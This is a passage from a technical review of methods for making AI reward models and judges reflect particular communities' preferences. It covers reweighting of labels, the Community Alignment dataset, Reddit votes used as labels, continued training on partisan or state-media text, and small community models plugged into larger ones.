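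A developer could learn the weights instead of fixing a rule in advance. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with equal weights and a small, trusted set of labels from the target domain. They train the reward model, calculate how slightly changing each pair's weight would have affected the model's loss on the trusted set, adjust the weights and repeat. With 155,577 labels from a public chatbot-rating site and a trusted set on science, mathematics and coding, this cut the loss on new examples by 15% compared with equal weights. The method doesn't assume that large disagreements are noise. But the trusted sets held 3,000 and 6,796 labels, about as many as or more than a PRISM country has in total, and Driss and colleagues didn't try the method on a national group.

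### When the answers barely differ

No weighting scheme can recover a preference that the raters had no chance to express. Suppose people score a reply by its quality plus w times how traditional it is, where w is positive for a devout group and negative for a secular one. The gap between two replies is then:

r(A) − r(B) = (quality of A − quality of B) + w × (tradition in A − tradition in B)

If both replies are equally secular, the last term is zero for any value of w. The devout group and the secular group will then choose the same reply, so a reward model trained on even a million such labels couldn't distinguish the two groups.

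Zhang and colleagues at Meta showed in the Community Alignment project that this happens in practice. The survey described earlier had a representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with a wedding toast, and each person saw 20 of them in a local language. Every prompt came with four replies: two that leaned towards opposite values, one balanced between them, and the default reply of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. People's choices varied far more than the models' replies.

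The main results exclude every case in which someone chose the default reply. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, while choosing at random would give 25%. Many people may have thought it was the best answer, regardless of the values it expressed. Labels collected this way mix quality with values, and a reward model trained on them has to separate the two.

The proposed remedy, which Zhang and colleagues call negatively correlated sampling, is to generate a set of replies together so that one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Its simplest form is the single instruction that made traditional replies much more common in the earlier example. That instruction also raised the share of sets with at least one security-minded reply from 30% to 53%.

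To test whether this helps training, they took PRISM's opening prompts and prepared three sets of replies. One came from a single model sampled in the usual way, one was PRISM's original set from 21 models, and one came from a single model told to vary its values. GPT-4o then played a rater who always prefers one value, and the researchers trained chatbots on its choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct expressed the value more after DPO than before, where 50% means no change:

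| Value the rater prefers | One model, usual sampling | PRISM's 21 models | One model, varied replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Security | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using one model with a better instruction worked far better than using 21 different models. GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with hand labels 86% of the time on one pair of values and 78% on the other. Its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference, because it both labelled and tested all three sets. However, the result comes from artificial, perfectly single-minded raters and from training chatbots, not reward models. A reward model should face the same limit, since it learns from the same pairs, but this experiment didn't measure how much varied replies would improve one.

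Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect labels from real people in two rounds in 2025. The resulting Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Participants were told to follow only their own opinions, and the median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can check whether a surprising label reflects one person's taste or a preference shared by others in the same country. Participants also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

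The dataset also has gaps. All participants needed some English to follow the instructions, half of the French participants had at least started a graduate degree, and 69% of the Indian participants were men. Zhang and colleagues provide smaller subsets, totaling 2,215 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance them by education. One American model, Llama, wrote all the replies, so the labels can only reveal differences that appeared in its replies when it was asked for diverse values.

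More varied replies don't guarantee a strong national signal either. In the survey, preferences differed far more within each country than between countries, perhaps because the prompts were about everyday matters and not politics. Agarwal and colleagues later trained chatbots on the Indian and Brazilian parts of Community Alignment, gave them 900 dilemmas, and compared their answers with national profiles from a separate study of culture. The Indian chatbot moved moderately closer to India's profile, but the Brazilian one came no closer to Brazil's. One reason may be that the raters reported their own preferences, not what is typical of Brazil.

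## Can votes in online communities train a local judge?

Few communities could afford to hire raters, as PRISM and Community Alignment did, but members of online forums rate each other's comments for free. On Reddit, a site divided into thousands of forums called subreddits, users vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) drew about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits in *COMPO*, nearly six times as many comparisons as Community Alignment has. Because members wrote the comments, they should differ from one another more than several replies from one chatbot do.

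### Turning scores into labels

A score of 50 may be high in one forum and ordinary in another, so Goyal and colleagues calculated percentiles separately for each forum, using the 95th as the cut-off for "high" comments and the 70th for "low" ones. They took these cut-offs from *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, which examined 16,000 highly upvoted comments. They then sampled 2,500 comments of each kind from each forum.

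Kumar and colleagues made preference pairs instead. Early comments usually collect more votes because more people see them, so the researchers kept a pair only if the later comment had at least twice as many upvotes, and they treated that comment as the preferred answer. For example, they would keep a pair in which the earlier comment had 40 upvotes and the later one had 90, but discard it if the counts were reversed. They also dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. The upvote ratio doesn't reflect how many people voted, so a pair with 4 and 2 upvotes counts as much as one with 4,000 and 2,000.

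Lin and Wei wanted a response distribution over several comments, which is harder to get. Reddit gives outside researchers only the net score, and a score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes or 100 and 95. They estimated the missing counts from the score and from r, the share of upvotes among the votes on the post itself. The simplest way to do this is to assume that a comment's votes split as the post's did:

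upvotes = r × score / (2r − 1)

If 80% of the votes on the post are upvotes and a comment scores 60, this gives 80 upvotes and 20 downvotes. Lin and Wei then add a few imaginary votes to each comment, to avoid extreme estimates for comments with very few real votes, and turn the upvotes into shares that sum to one. But this assumption gives every comment under a post the same r, so r cancels out. Comments that score 60, 30 and 10 get shares of 60%, 30% and 10% before the smoothing, whatever r is, and the method still can't distinguish the two comments that score 5.

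These shares also aren't shares of people, because one member can upvote all the comments or none. A survey respondent picks one option from a list that everyone sees in full, while a Reddit user may vote on the first comment and never scroll to the fourth. A comment that splits a forum evenly gets a score near zero, like one that nobody noticed, so net scores hide the disagreement that a response distribution should show.

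### Prompted and tuned judges on 15 forums

Goyal and colleagues studied forums on gaming, science, advice, politics, and questions and answers. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, whether each comment would reach the top 5% in its forum. They also used LoRA to tune two open 4-billion-parameter models to answer "high" or "low", and trained two encoders, much smaller models that classify text but don't write it. The table shows AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. The parent comment is the one being replied to.

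| Judge | Comment alone | With forum description and parent comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B, tuned | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| BERT, tuned encoder | 0.71 | – |
| ModernBERT, tuned encoder | 0.74 | – |

The fairest comparison is between the prompted and tuned language models, which all answer with a label instead of a graded score. AUROC equals accuracy for such judges when the test set has as many high comments as low ones, as it does here. GPT-4o at its best therefore judged about 62% of the comments correctly, and the tuned Gemma about 71%. Most of Gemma's gain from context came from the parent comment. A description of the forum added little, perhaps because tuning had already taught the model much of what the description contains.

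The judges given a plain prompt missed more than 80% of the comments that their forums had valued. Goyal and colleagues suspect that safety training has taught these models to confuse valuable comments with polite and inoffensive ones. The prompt may also be to blame, because it asked about the top 5% when half of the test comments were in the top 5%. A judge that applied that figure literally would have rejected nearly all of the test comments. The tuned models, by contrast, had learned from equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring comments.

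However, a more lenient judge wouldn't have solved the problem. When Goyal and colleagues told the judges to use a standard list of human values to compare the comment's values with the forum's, the share of valued comments the judges missed fell by nearly 30 percentage points. AUROC stayed the same, so the judges must also have approved about 30 percentage points more of the comments that should have failed.

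The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes, ten from each forum. The model often rejected comments that members liked if they were short or obvious, or contained swearing or in-jokes. In forums that demand expertise, it sometimes approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

Votes seem to reflect different standards in different forums. Goyal and colleagues trained a simpler statistical model on measurable features of the comments and checked how each feature affected its predictions. Polite, supportive and agreeable language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in the advice forums, but it slightly lowered the prediction in gaming, science and politics. Writing in the first person raised the prediction in advice forums, where members share their experiences, and lowered it in science.

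### How far does the result extend?

All the comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and the researchers split them at random, so no judge was tested on votes cast after its training period. A judge trained on votes from 2016 may reflect standards that its forum has since dropped. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that both r/democrats and r/republican valued humour and supportiveness more around the 2020 US election, then less and less until 2023.

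The task is also easier than judging comments on a real forum, because it leaves out the middle of the range. When Goyal and colleagues counted only the top 1% as "high", ModernBERT's score rose from 0.74 to 0.79, and when they counted the top 10%, it fell to 0.70. The order of the four models they retested didn't change, so the advantage of tuning doesn't depend on the cut-off. But even the broadest version left out many ordinary comments, and including them would probably lower every score further. It's unclear how many comments were left out, because the main text defines "low" as below the 70th percentile and an appendix defines it as the bottom 30%. The main test excluded 25% of comments under the first definition and 65% under the second.

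It is also unclear whether the language models were tuned separately for each forum. The methods section describes LoRA training on each forum's own data, but the limitations section leaves forum-specific LoRA to future work. The encoders' scores come from separate models for each forum, which did better than models trained on all 15 forums together.

Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, so 0.62 isn't a limit for prompted judges in general, though it's an open question whether the newer models predict votes better. GPT-5-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o, which suggests that a model can reason well and still predict a forum's preferences poorly. Two other papers tested prompting on tasks that didn't involve votes. In *Steer-Bench*, the best of 13 models answered about 65% of questions on subreddits' norms correctly, compared with 81% for human experts. *Modeling Community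 Attitude Through Reaction Tone* tested frontier models on how communities react to news events, and found that naming the community in the prompt didn't reliably make the simulated reactions more realistic.

### Training with the forum's name

Instead of a separate judge for each forum, a developer can train one judge that reads the forum's name. Kumar and colleagues did this with reward models built on Llama-2-7B. They used the Bradley-Terry loss, but put the subreddit's name in front of the question and comment, and trained a second version without the name for comparison. The table shows the percentage of held-back pairs that each version ranked correctly:

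| Subject of the forums | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 |

Including the forum's name added only 0.7 points on average, and the judge was already 14.5 points above guessing without it. One explanation is that forums on the same subject mostly agree about what makes a good comment. Another is that the question often reveals the forum. A question about string theory probably comes from a physics forum, so the judge can adapt to that forum without its name. Kumar and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they trained chatbots on the same pairs. The easier it was to guess the forum from the question, the less often the name improved the answer, although the effect was small.

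For the chatbots, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B to write the preferred comments and then used DPO on the pairs, again with and without the forum's name. GPT-4 compared two answers to each question and predicted which would get more upvotes in that forum. It picked the answer from the model trained with names 55% of the time for the gender forums, 56% for science, 57% for finance, 60% for politics and 62% for history.

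In a group-swap test, the researchers also gave the chatbot the name of a random forum on the same subject. GPT-4 preferred the answer written with the right name in 52% of cases for finance and 59% for politics. The chatbot had therefore learned something about individual forums, and more about political ones, but using the wrong name often made the answer no worse.

People gave similar verdicts in a smaller test on eight forums. They preferred the version trained with names 46.5% of the time and the other version 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% against 27.6%. The people were Reddit users whose background matched the forum, though not necessarily members, and those who didn't know the forum spent five to ten minutes reading it first. Like GPT-4, they were predicting upvotes, and they often disagreed with each other.

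About 14% of the answers from the version with names were marked as gibberish by at least one person, compared with 19% from the other version, so some of the lead may come from fluency rather than a better fit with the forum. The results for history were mixed, although the largest improvement in GPT-4's evaluation had been there. Both chatbots were tuned on votes, so the test measures what the name adds to that training, not how a tuned model compares with a strong prompted one.

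### Thousands of forums, many of them small

Lin and Wei covered far more communities, with 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. Their comments are also more recent, dating from December 2020 to September 2025. Each question comes with a profile of the community. Lin and Wei chose comments that differed in popularity and emotional tone, and removed any that were too similar.

None of the 17 prompted models was good at picking the comment that the community liked best. DeepSeek-V3 did best, picking correctly 40.3% of the time, followed by GPT-4o at 38.6%. Guessing among about four comments would be correct roughly 25% of the time. The models were even worse at ranking the comments. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the community's and 0 means no relation, the best model, Grok-4, scored 0.17.

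Yet GPT-4o did very well at the reverse task, picking the right community from a list 84.3% of the time when given the question, the comments and the community's vote shares. The topic and vocabulary may be enough to identify a forum, so a model can identify a community correctly and still fail to predict what it prefers. More detail about the community did help, as the models did better with an AI-written summary than with basic facts about the subreddit, and better still with its raw conversations.

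Accuracy fell in forums with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei attribute this to there being less data about those forums, which is plausible, since a model's training data will include far more text from a forum with millions of members than from one with a few hundred. But the labels in small forums are probably less reliable too. If two comments have scores of 3 and 2, two more voters could reverse their order, so even a judge that correctly predicted the members' real preferences would get many of these questions wrong. A developer could fix the shortage of data by collecting more of the forum's text, but making the labels more reliable would require more voters.

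Lin and Wei then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their community preferences, but they tested it on a different task. They used *SocioBench*, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues built from an international social survey of more than 480,000 people in over 30 countries. The model has to predict how a person with a given profile answered. The tuned model did better than prompting with the person's demographic details, but Lin and Wei show the improvement only in a chart and don't state its size.

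Tuning on votes can't have improved accuracy by much. With a full profile, the tuned model's normalised accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.44 across the survey's ten subjects, and Wang and colleagues had found that language models generally score between 30% and 40%. Tuning on votes beat a method that drew on past statements by social media users with the same demographics on every subject except social inequality, but combining the two gave no consistent gain. The result suggests that a model can learn something about people's opinions elsewhere from Reddit votes, but it doesn't show whether the tuned model became a better judge of Reddit comments.

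### Approval, timing or a good joke?

The best evidence on what votes measure comes from Park and colleagues, who trained a separate predictor for each of 13 subreddits on comments from 2019 to 2023. They started each predictor from an older model already trained on 133 million examples of Reddit data, and trained it to predict the logarithm of a comment's score so that a few huge scores wouldn't dominate. They checked how often each predictor put two random comments from its subreddit in the right order.

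With only the comment's text, the predictors averaged 61.7% accuracy. Adding the post's title raised this to 66.1%, and adding the time raised it to 73.9%. The time helped in all 13 forums, and most in r/askwomen, where accuracy rose from 66.3% to 80.8%, the highest of any forum. Adding the commenter's identity did not raise the average further, although it added 2.5 points in r/libertarian.

A chatbot's reply has no posting time, so a judge that scores chatbot replies can't use timing, and its accuracy is likely to be nearer 62% or 66% than 74%. Timing also distorts training, because early comments tend to get higher scores, and a judge that isn't given posting times learns to reward whatever the text of those comments happens to have in common. Kumar and colleagues' rule about later comments removes the simplest form of this problem but not all of it, because a late comment that gets a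 few quick upvotes may move up the page, where more people see it and vote for it.

Such an advantage can spread to other systems. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the AI search tool that Reddit runs on its own comments, found that the tool's choice of comments was linked to their visibility. The link remained after checks for other explanations, such as visible comments answering the question more directly.

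Votes depend on more than timing and visibility. *The Language of Approval* used statistical methods designed to isolate cause and effect, and concluded that a post's wording changes how a community receives it. Park and colleagues studied the same question by having Llama-3-8B rewrite comments at five levels of humour, formality and other qualities. They then used their predictors to score each version, keeping the post and time the same so that neither could explain a difference in scores. No community member voted on the rewritten comments, so the results are only as reliable as the predictors.

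By this test, r/askscience prefers serious comments, as its ban on jokes would suggest. All four finance forums prefer humorous comments, and r/wallstreetbets, which is known for risky trades and profane slang, strongly dislikes serious ones. Members may sincerely like a joke, so humour isn't an error in the data as timing is. But people who upvote a joke about losing their savings don't necessarily want jokes from a chatbot when they ask how to invest. A judge trained on those votes would be fairly good at predicting what entertains the forum, but poor at predicting which advice its members would trust.

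Votes can also depart from a community's own rules. *The Language of Approval* found a persistent gap between the written guidelines of the subreddits it studied and the kinds of posts that do well there. Some voters may not belong to the community. Park and colleagues note that political forums have rules against brigading, in which outsiders arrive in large numbers to sway the votes.

Moderators' decisions could also serve as labels. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) describes a tool that shows moderators promising posts and comments, so that they can encourage good contributions as well as remove bad ones. It uses a separate model for each subreddit, trained on scores, with the aim that predictions match the moderators' experience of their own communities. The tool is designed so that a forum can replace this model with one trained on its moderators' decisions. Those labels would be much less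 sensitive to timing and popular jokes, but they would come from a handful of people, who may not share other members' tastes.

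## How does training on partisan or regional text change a model's judgments?

A vote at least records that somebody approved of something. Most of what a community writes has no votes or labels attached, so a developer who wants to use it has to rely on the way language models learn in the first place. Continued training takes a finished model and gives it more raw text to predict, this time from one community. For each word, the training program computes:

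loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

The loss is 3.9 if the model gave the right word a 2% probability, and 2.3 if it gave the word 10%. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which process text but don't generate it, are trained in nearly the same way, except that they predict words hidden throughout a passage.

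This training doesn't mark which views the community approves of. A model trained repeatedly on "Dr. Fauci is a hero" learns that "hero" tends to follow "Dr. Fauci is a", just as it would learn a common spelling mistake. To get judgments from the resulting community model, researchers have had it complete sentences or answer questions, or have trained it again on an ordinary labelling task.

### Tweets by Democrats and Republicans

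Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, trained two copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, one on tweets by Democrats and the other on tweets by Republicans. They classified American Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. This gave 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans. Each copy trained on about 4.76 million tweets posted between January 2019 and 10 April 2020.

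The tweets stop there because a national election survey began that day, in which 3,080 adults rated 30 public figures and groups from 0 to 100. For each figure or group, both models wrote 1,000 completions of a prompt such as "Joe Biden is the". A sentiment classifier scored each completion as −1, 0 or 1. The researchers then checked whether the party whose model had the higher average score was also the party whose voters gave the higher rating in the survey.

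The models picked the right party for 97.3% of the items, or about 29 out of 30. The item they missed was white people, whom the two parties rated less than 6 points apart. Accuracy fell to 84.7% when the prompt contained only the item's name.

Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items, so a judge that always answered "Democrats" would score 70%. Searching each party's tweets for a surname and averaging the sentiment of the matches scored 93.3%. GPT-3 Curie, an untuned model told to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, also scored 93.3% with its best prompt. The community models therefore lead by about one item. With their best prompt, 65% of the tweets generated by the Republican model and 70% of those generated by the Democratic model already appeared in the training data, so the method may not be very different from the search. It also predicts only which party is more favourable,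 not how large the gap is.

### News that a group reads

A harder test is whether a model's probabilities follow the share of people who choose each answer. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) ran this test on models trained on the news people read instead of the posts they write. They adapted BERT separately to coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and National Public Radio, with an average of 384 articles per outlet. The articles came from the week before a Pew survey that asked people for their main source of news.

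The researchers rewrote the survey questions as sentences with a gap, such as one saying that closing most businesses "is [blank]" to deal with the outbreak. They added up the probabilities of "necessary" and its synonyms, then divided the total by the probability the original BERT gave to "necessary". The score reflects how training on the week's news changed the model's predictions.

These scores correlated at 0.46 with the share of each outlet's audience that chose each answer, compared with 0.27 for the original BERT. A regression on the scores explained about 27% of the variation in the shares, and its predictions were typically off by about 24 percentage points. The fit was better for audiences that followed the news closely.

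The correlation also depended on the question. In a second test, on consumer confidence, it was 0.38 for questions about how the national economy had changed, but negative for questions about changes in people's own finances. News coverage describes the country, but people know their own finances without it. A community model will probably also do poorly on questions about things that members know from their own lives and seldom read or write about.

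### From partisan text to verdicts

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) had partisan models judge text. They collected six bodies of text of about the same size: left, centre and right news, left and right subreddits, and non-political subreddits to serve as the centre. They chose established media sources to find out whether text that isn't openly hateful can still bias a model's judgments. To avoid creating hateful models, they removed text that a classifier flagged as potentially hateful. Later researchers reused the six bodies of text to build plug-in models.

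They first trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each corpus and gave them the Political Compass test, which has 62 statements and scores the respondent on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the left and liberal ends, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. Most shifts were small, but left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). On average, RoBERTa's social score changed by 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news, while its economic score changed by 0.61 after Reddit and 0.90 after news.

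Feng and colleagues worried that somebody could build an extreme model by adding more partisan text or repeating it more often. When they tried both with RoBERTa, the model stayed near the centre on economic questions and moved somewhat on social ones, but it didn't come close to 10 or −10, the ends of the scale. This is mildly reassuring, though they tested only one small model with a simple training method and don't rule out that a more determined attempt would work.

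For the judging test, they took the original RoBERTa and the four versions trained on left or right text, and tuned all five on the same labelled examples of hate speech. The labels and settings were identical, so partisan text was the only planned difference between the models. The table shows the four partisan models' scores out of 100 for hate speech aimed at each group:

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
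|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

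The left-leaning models did better on hate speech against minorities and women, by 0.3 to 1.6 points when the two models on each side are averaged. The right-leaning models did better by 0.9 points for Christians and white people. Feng and colleagues also describe the right-leaning models as better at detecting hatred of men, but that is true only of the one trained on news. The one trained on Reddit posts had the lowest score for men, 3.2 points below the news model. This is the largest gap in the table, and it is between two right-leaning models, so the source of the text can matter as much as its politics.

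Partisan text had a larger effect on how well the models detected misinformation in items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The original RoBERTa scored 88.8 overall, the left-leaning models 88.6 and 87.8, and the right-leaning ones 86.5 and 86.0. The models also tended to be stricter with the other side. For example, both left-leaning models accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water bills in Flint, and both right-leaning models accepted a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime.

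The results by news source follow this pattern. The model trained on left-leaning news averaged 87.0 on five left-leaning outlets, including CNN and the New York Times, and 91.2 on five right-leaning ones, including Fox News and Breitbart. Feng and colleagues report the opposite tendency for the right-leaning models. This evidence is thin, though, because some outlets may have had very few test items. If the scores are plain accuracies, the Washington Times's 82.35 could be 14 correct out of 17, and the National Review's 96.30 could be 26 out of 27. One more mistake would then lower the first score by about 6 points and the second by about 4.

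The bigger problem for someone building a community judge is that these scores compare every model with one shared set of labels, not with the verdicts of people on the left or the right. If a model trained on conservative text misses more hate speech against Black people, it may be judging as conservatives would, or it may just be a worse classifier. Telling which is true would require labels from conservative raters.

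Combining the partisan models raised the score to 90.2 on one hate-speech test and 90.9 on misinformation, compared with 88.8 and 88.6 for the best single partisan model. But the gain may not come from their partisanship, because combining models often helps whatever their politics, and the comparison was with single models rather than a group of non-partisan ones.

### Turning forum text into questions and answers

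A model trained only on raw posts can continue posts well but follows instructions poorly. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) therefore used GPT-4o to convert posts into training examples first. The researchers sorted comments from five political subreddits and three about diet by topic, then showed GPT-4o batches of 50 comments from each community on the same topic. GPT-4o wrote open-ended questions meant to divide the communities, and answered each question for each community based on its comments. On taxing legal marijuana, for instance, its answer for r/Liberal was to fund public services, and its answer for r/Conservative was to keep taxes low to avoid strengthening the black market.

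GPT-4o also wrote multiple-choice questions for testing. He and colleagues used the open-ended answers to tune separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 for each community, then tested them on topics absent from the training examples. The table shows the average percentage of questions on which each version chose the answer GPT-4o had assigned to the community. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model and subject | Prompted with the forum's name | Tuned, no name | Tuned, with name |
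|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, politics | 54.9 | 55.5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-3.5, politics | 64.2 | 62.6 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, diet | 58.9 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5, diet | 61.1 | 63.7 | 62.6 |

Fine-tuning without naming the forum did about as well as naming it in a prompt. Using both added 6.0 and 2.3 points over the prompt alone in politics, and about 1.5 points in diet. The method costs only $2 to $5 per subject for GPT-4o, and it also works for a community with no recognised name. But each community's test was small. For example, r/Liberal's scores of 58.3% and 61.1% match 21 and 22 correct answers out of 36.

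GPT-4o also wrote both the training answers and the answer key, so a tuned model may score well because it has learned GPT-4o's impression of the forum. He et al. acknowledge this and had people check some of the answers. They also note that a single correct answer per community leaves out members who disagree with the majority.

### Newer models and national text

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 train a current model on a community's text and then test its judgments. Most of these measure how the model's political leaning changes, not whether it matches the community more closely.

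The nearest thing to a test of judgment is by Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They had simulated users argue with a model for five turns and recorded whether it ended up accepting the user's argument. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions, each for their own reasons. They then trained two Qwen3 models, using LoRA, on 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia or on the matching articles from Grokipedia, the rival encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The table shows how much more often the models accepted left-wing users' arguments than right-wing users', in percentage points after statistical adjustment:

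| Model | Before training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed the gap in both models, since the −1.2 is too small to distinguish from zero. This effect is much larger than the one Feng and colleagues found on hate speech, perhaps because no labelled training followed that could have made the models' judgments more similar again. Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, so part of the change may come from training on encyclopedia articles of any kind. A model that accepts both sides equally often does not necessarily judge as a conservative would.

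The strongest evidence on national text concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 2 13B on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, then asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. After training on only 6,400 articles, the model answered more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. They repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

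Two comparisons help separate the effect of scripted news from the effects of its language and subject. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media, on the same topics and dates, changed the model's answers less than scripted articles did, as did a random sample of Chinese web pages. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on web pages still answered that China is an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news called it a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the training text.

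Other projects use relevant text but measure something other than changes in a model's judgments. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) trained Granite 4.1-3B, a small 2026 model, on threads from Reddit communities. A classifier was about 2.6 times as good as chance at identifying which of ten communities a generated reply was meant for, but the study tested style, not opinions. *ParliaBench* (2025) trains models to write speeches for British parties. *Llama meets EU* (2024) is closer to the question. It adapts a Llama 2 chat model to speeches by parties in the European Parliament and tests it with a voting-advice questionnaire. For national corpora, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) offers 118 million articles from state media. Researchers have paid even less attention to text from regions within a country.

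### Whose words does the model learn?

A model trained on a community's text is influenced more by members who write more, whereas a survey counts each person once. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members and 50 of them write 80% of the posts. If 70% of those 50 support a policy and only 30% of the other members do, then 32% of the membership supports it. But if supporters in each group post as often as the rest of that group, they write 62% of all posts, and a model trained on those posts learns that the forum is in favour. Taking the same number of posts from each member would help, but members who never post would still be missing.

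Researchers often narrow the sample further. Jiang and colleagues kept only users who had posted at least ten original tweets both before and after the 2020 election period, and who followed no politician from the other party. These filters exclude members who rarely post and many moderates. The researchers used equal numbers of tweets from each party, although Twitter had about 2.65 Democrats for every Republican, but this balance doesn't make either party's sample representative. Both of their models rated Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination, near the top of 16 public figures, which the researchers attributed to the kind of people who use Twitter.

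People's posts also differ in topic and tone from their answers to pollsters. In the April 2020 survey, Republicans and Democrats rated Anthony Fauci, the public face of the government's pandemic response, only 8.4 points apart on the 100-point scale. Yet when Jiang and colleagues prompted their models with "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" and the Republican model's was "liar". Party members who thought he was doing a reasonable job had little reason to tweet about it.

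The writers of national text may not belong to the community. Scripted news gives the Chinese government's account of China, so training on it moves a model towards the government's view, whether or not Chinese citizens share it. Waight and colleagues found text matching state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the documents in a large Chinese web collection, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Avoiding official websites wouldn't keep most of this text out, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

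Surveys have distortions too. He et al. point out that people may skip sensitive questions or shade their answers to seem more acceptable, which is part of the appeal of forum text. When a community model and a poll disagree, the poll may be wrong, particularly about views that members would share with each other but not with an interviewer.

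## How do small community models work as plug-ins to a larger model?

A small model trained on a community's text may pick up some of its views, but it usually makes a poor judge because it reasons and follows instructions less well than a large one. Training the large model instead is expensive, and impossible if its owner neither releases the weights nor offers fine-tuning. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) proposes having small community models write comments on a question, which a larger model reads before it answers, so that only the small models need training.

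The researchers made six community models by using LoRA to train copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. They trained each copy on one of six collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news and social media, which earlier researchers had used to train RoBERTa. In the main tests, the larger model was Llama-2-13B or ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), and all of these models are now obsolete.

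### One question in three modes

A Pew poll asked gun owners whether having a gun "as part of a gun collection" was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason for owning one. In Modular Pluralism, each community model first answers this question and explains its answer in a short comment. The next step depends on what the developer wants.

To give an overview of opinion, the larger model summarises all six comments in one answer. It might write that some owners enjoy collecting, while many others want a gun only for protection. The paper calls this Overton pluralism, after the range of views a society considers acceptable. The summary doesn't pick an option, so it gives a judge background rather than a verdict.

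For a named group such as Republicans, the developer asks the larger model which of the six comments best reflects that group. It might pick the comment from the community model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. The developer then puts that comment in the prompt, has the larger model answer the question as a Republican, and reads the probability it gives each option. No rule links a group to a particular community model, so the larger model may choose a left-leaning model's comment for the next question.

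For a whole population, the larger model answers the question six times, each time with a different comment, and the developer averages the six distributions:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆

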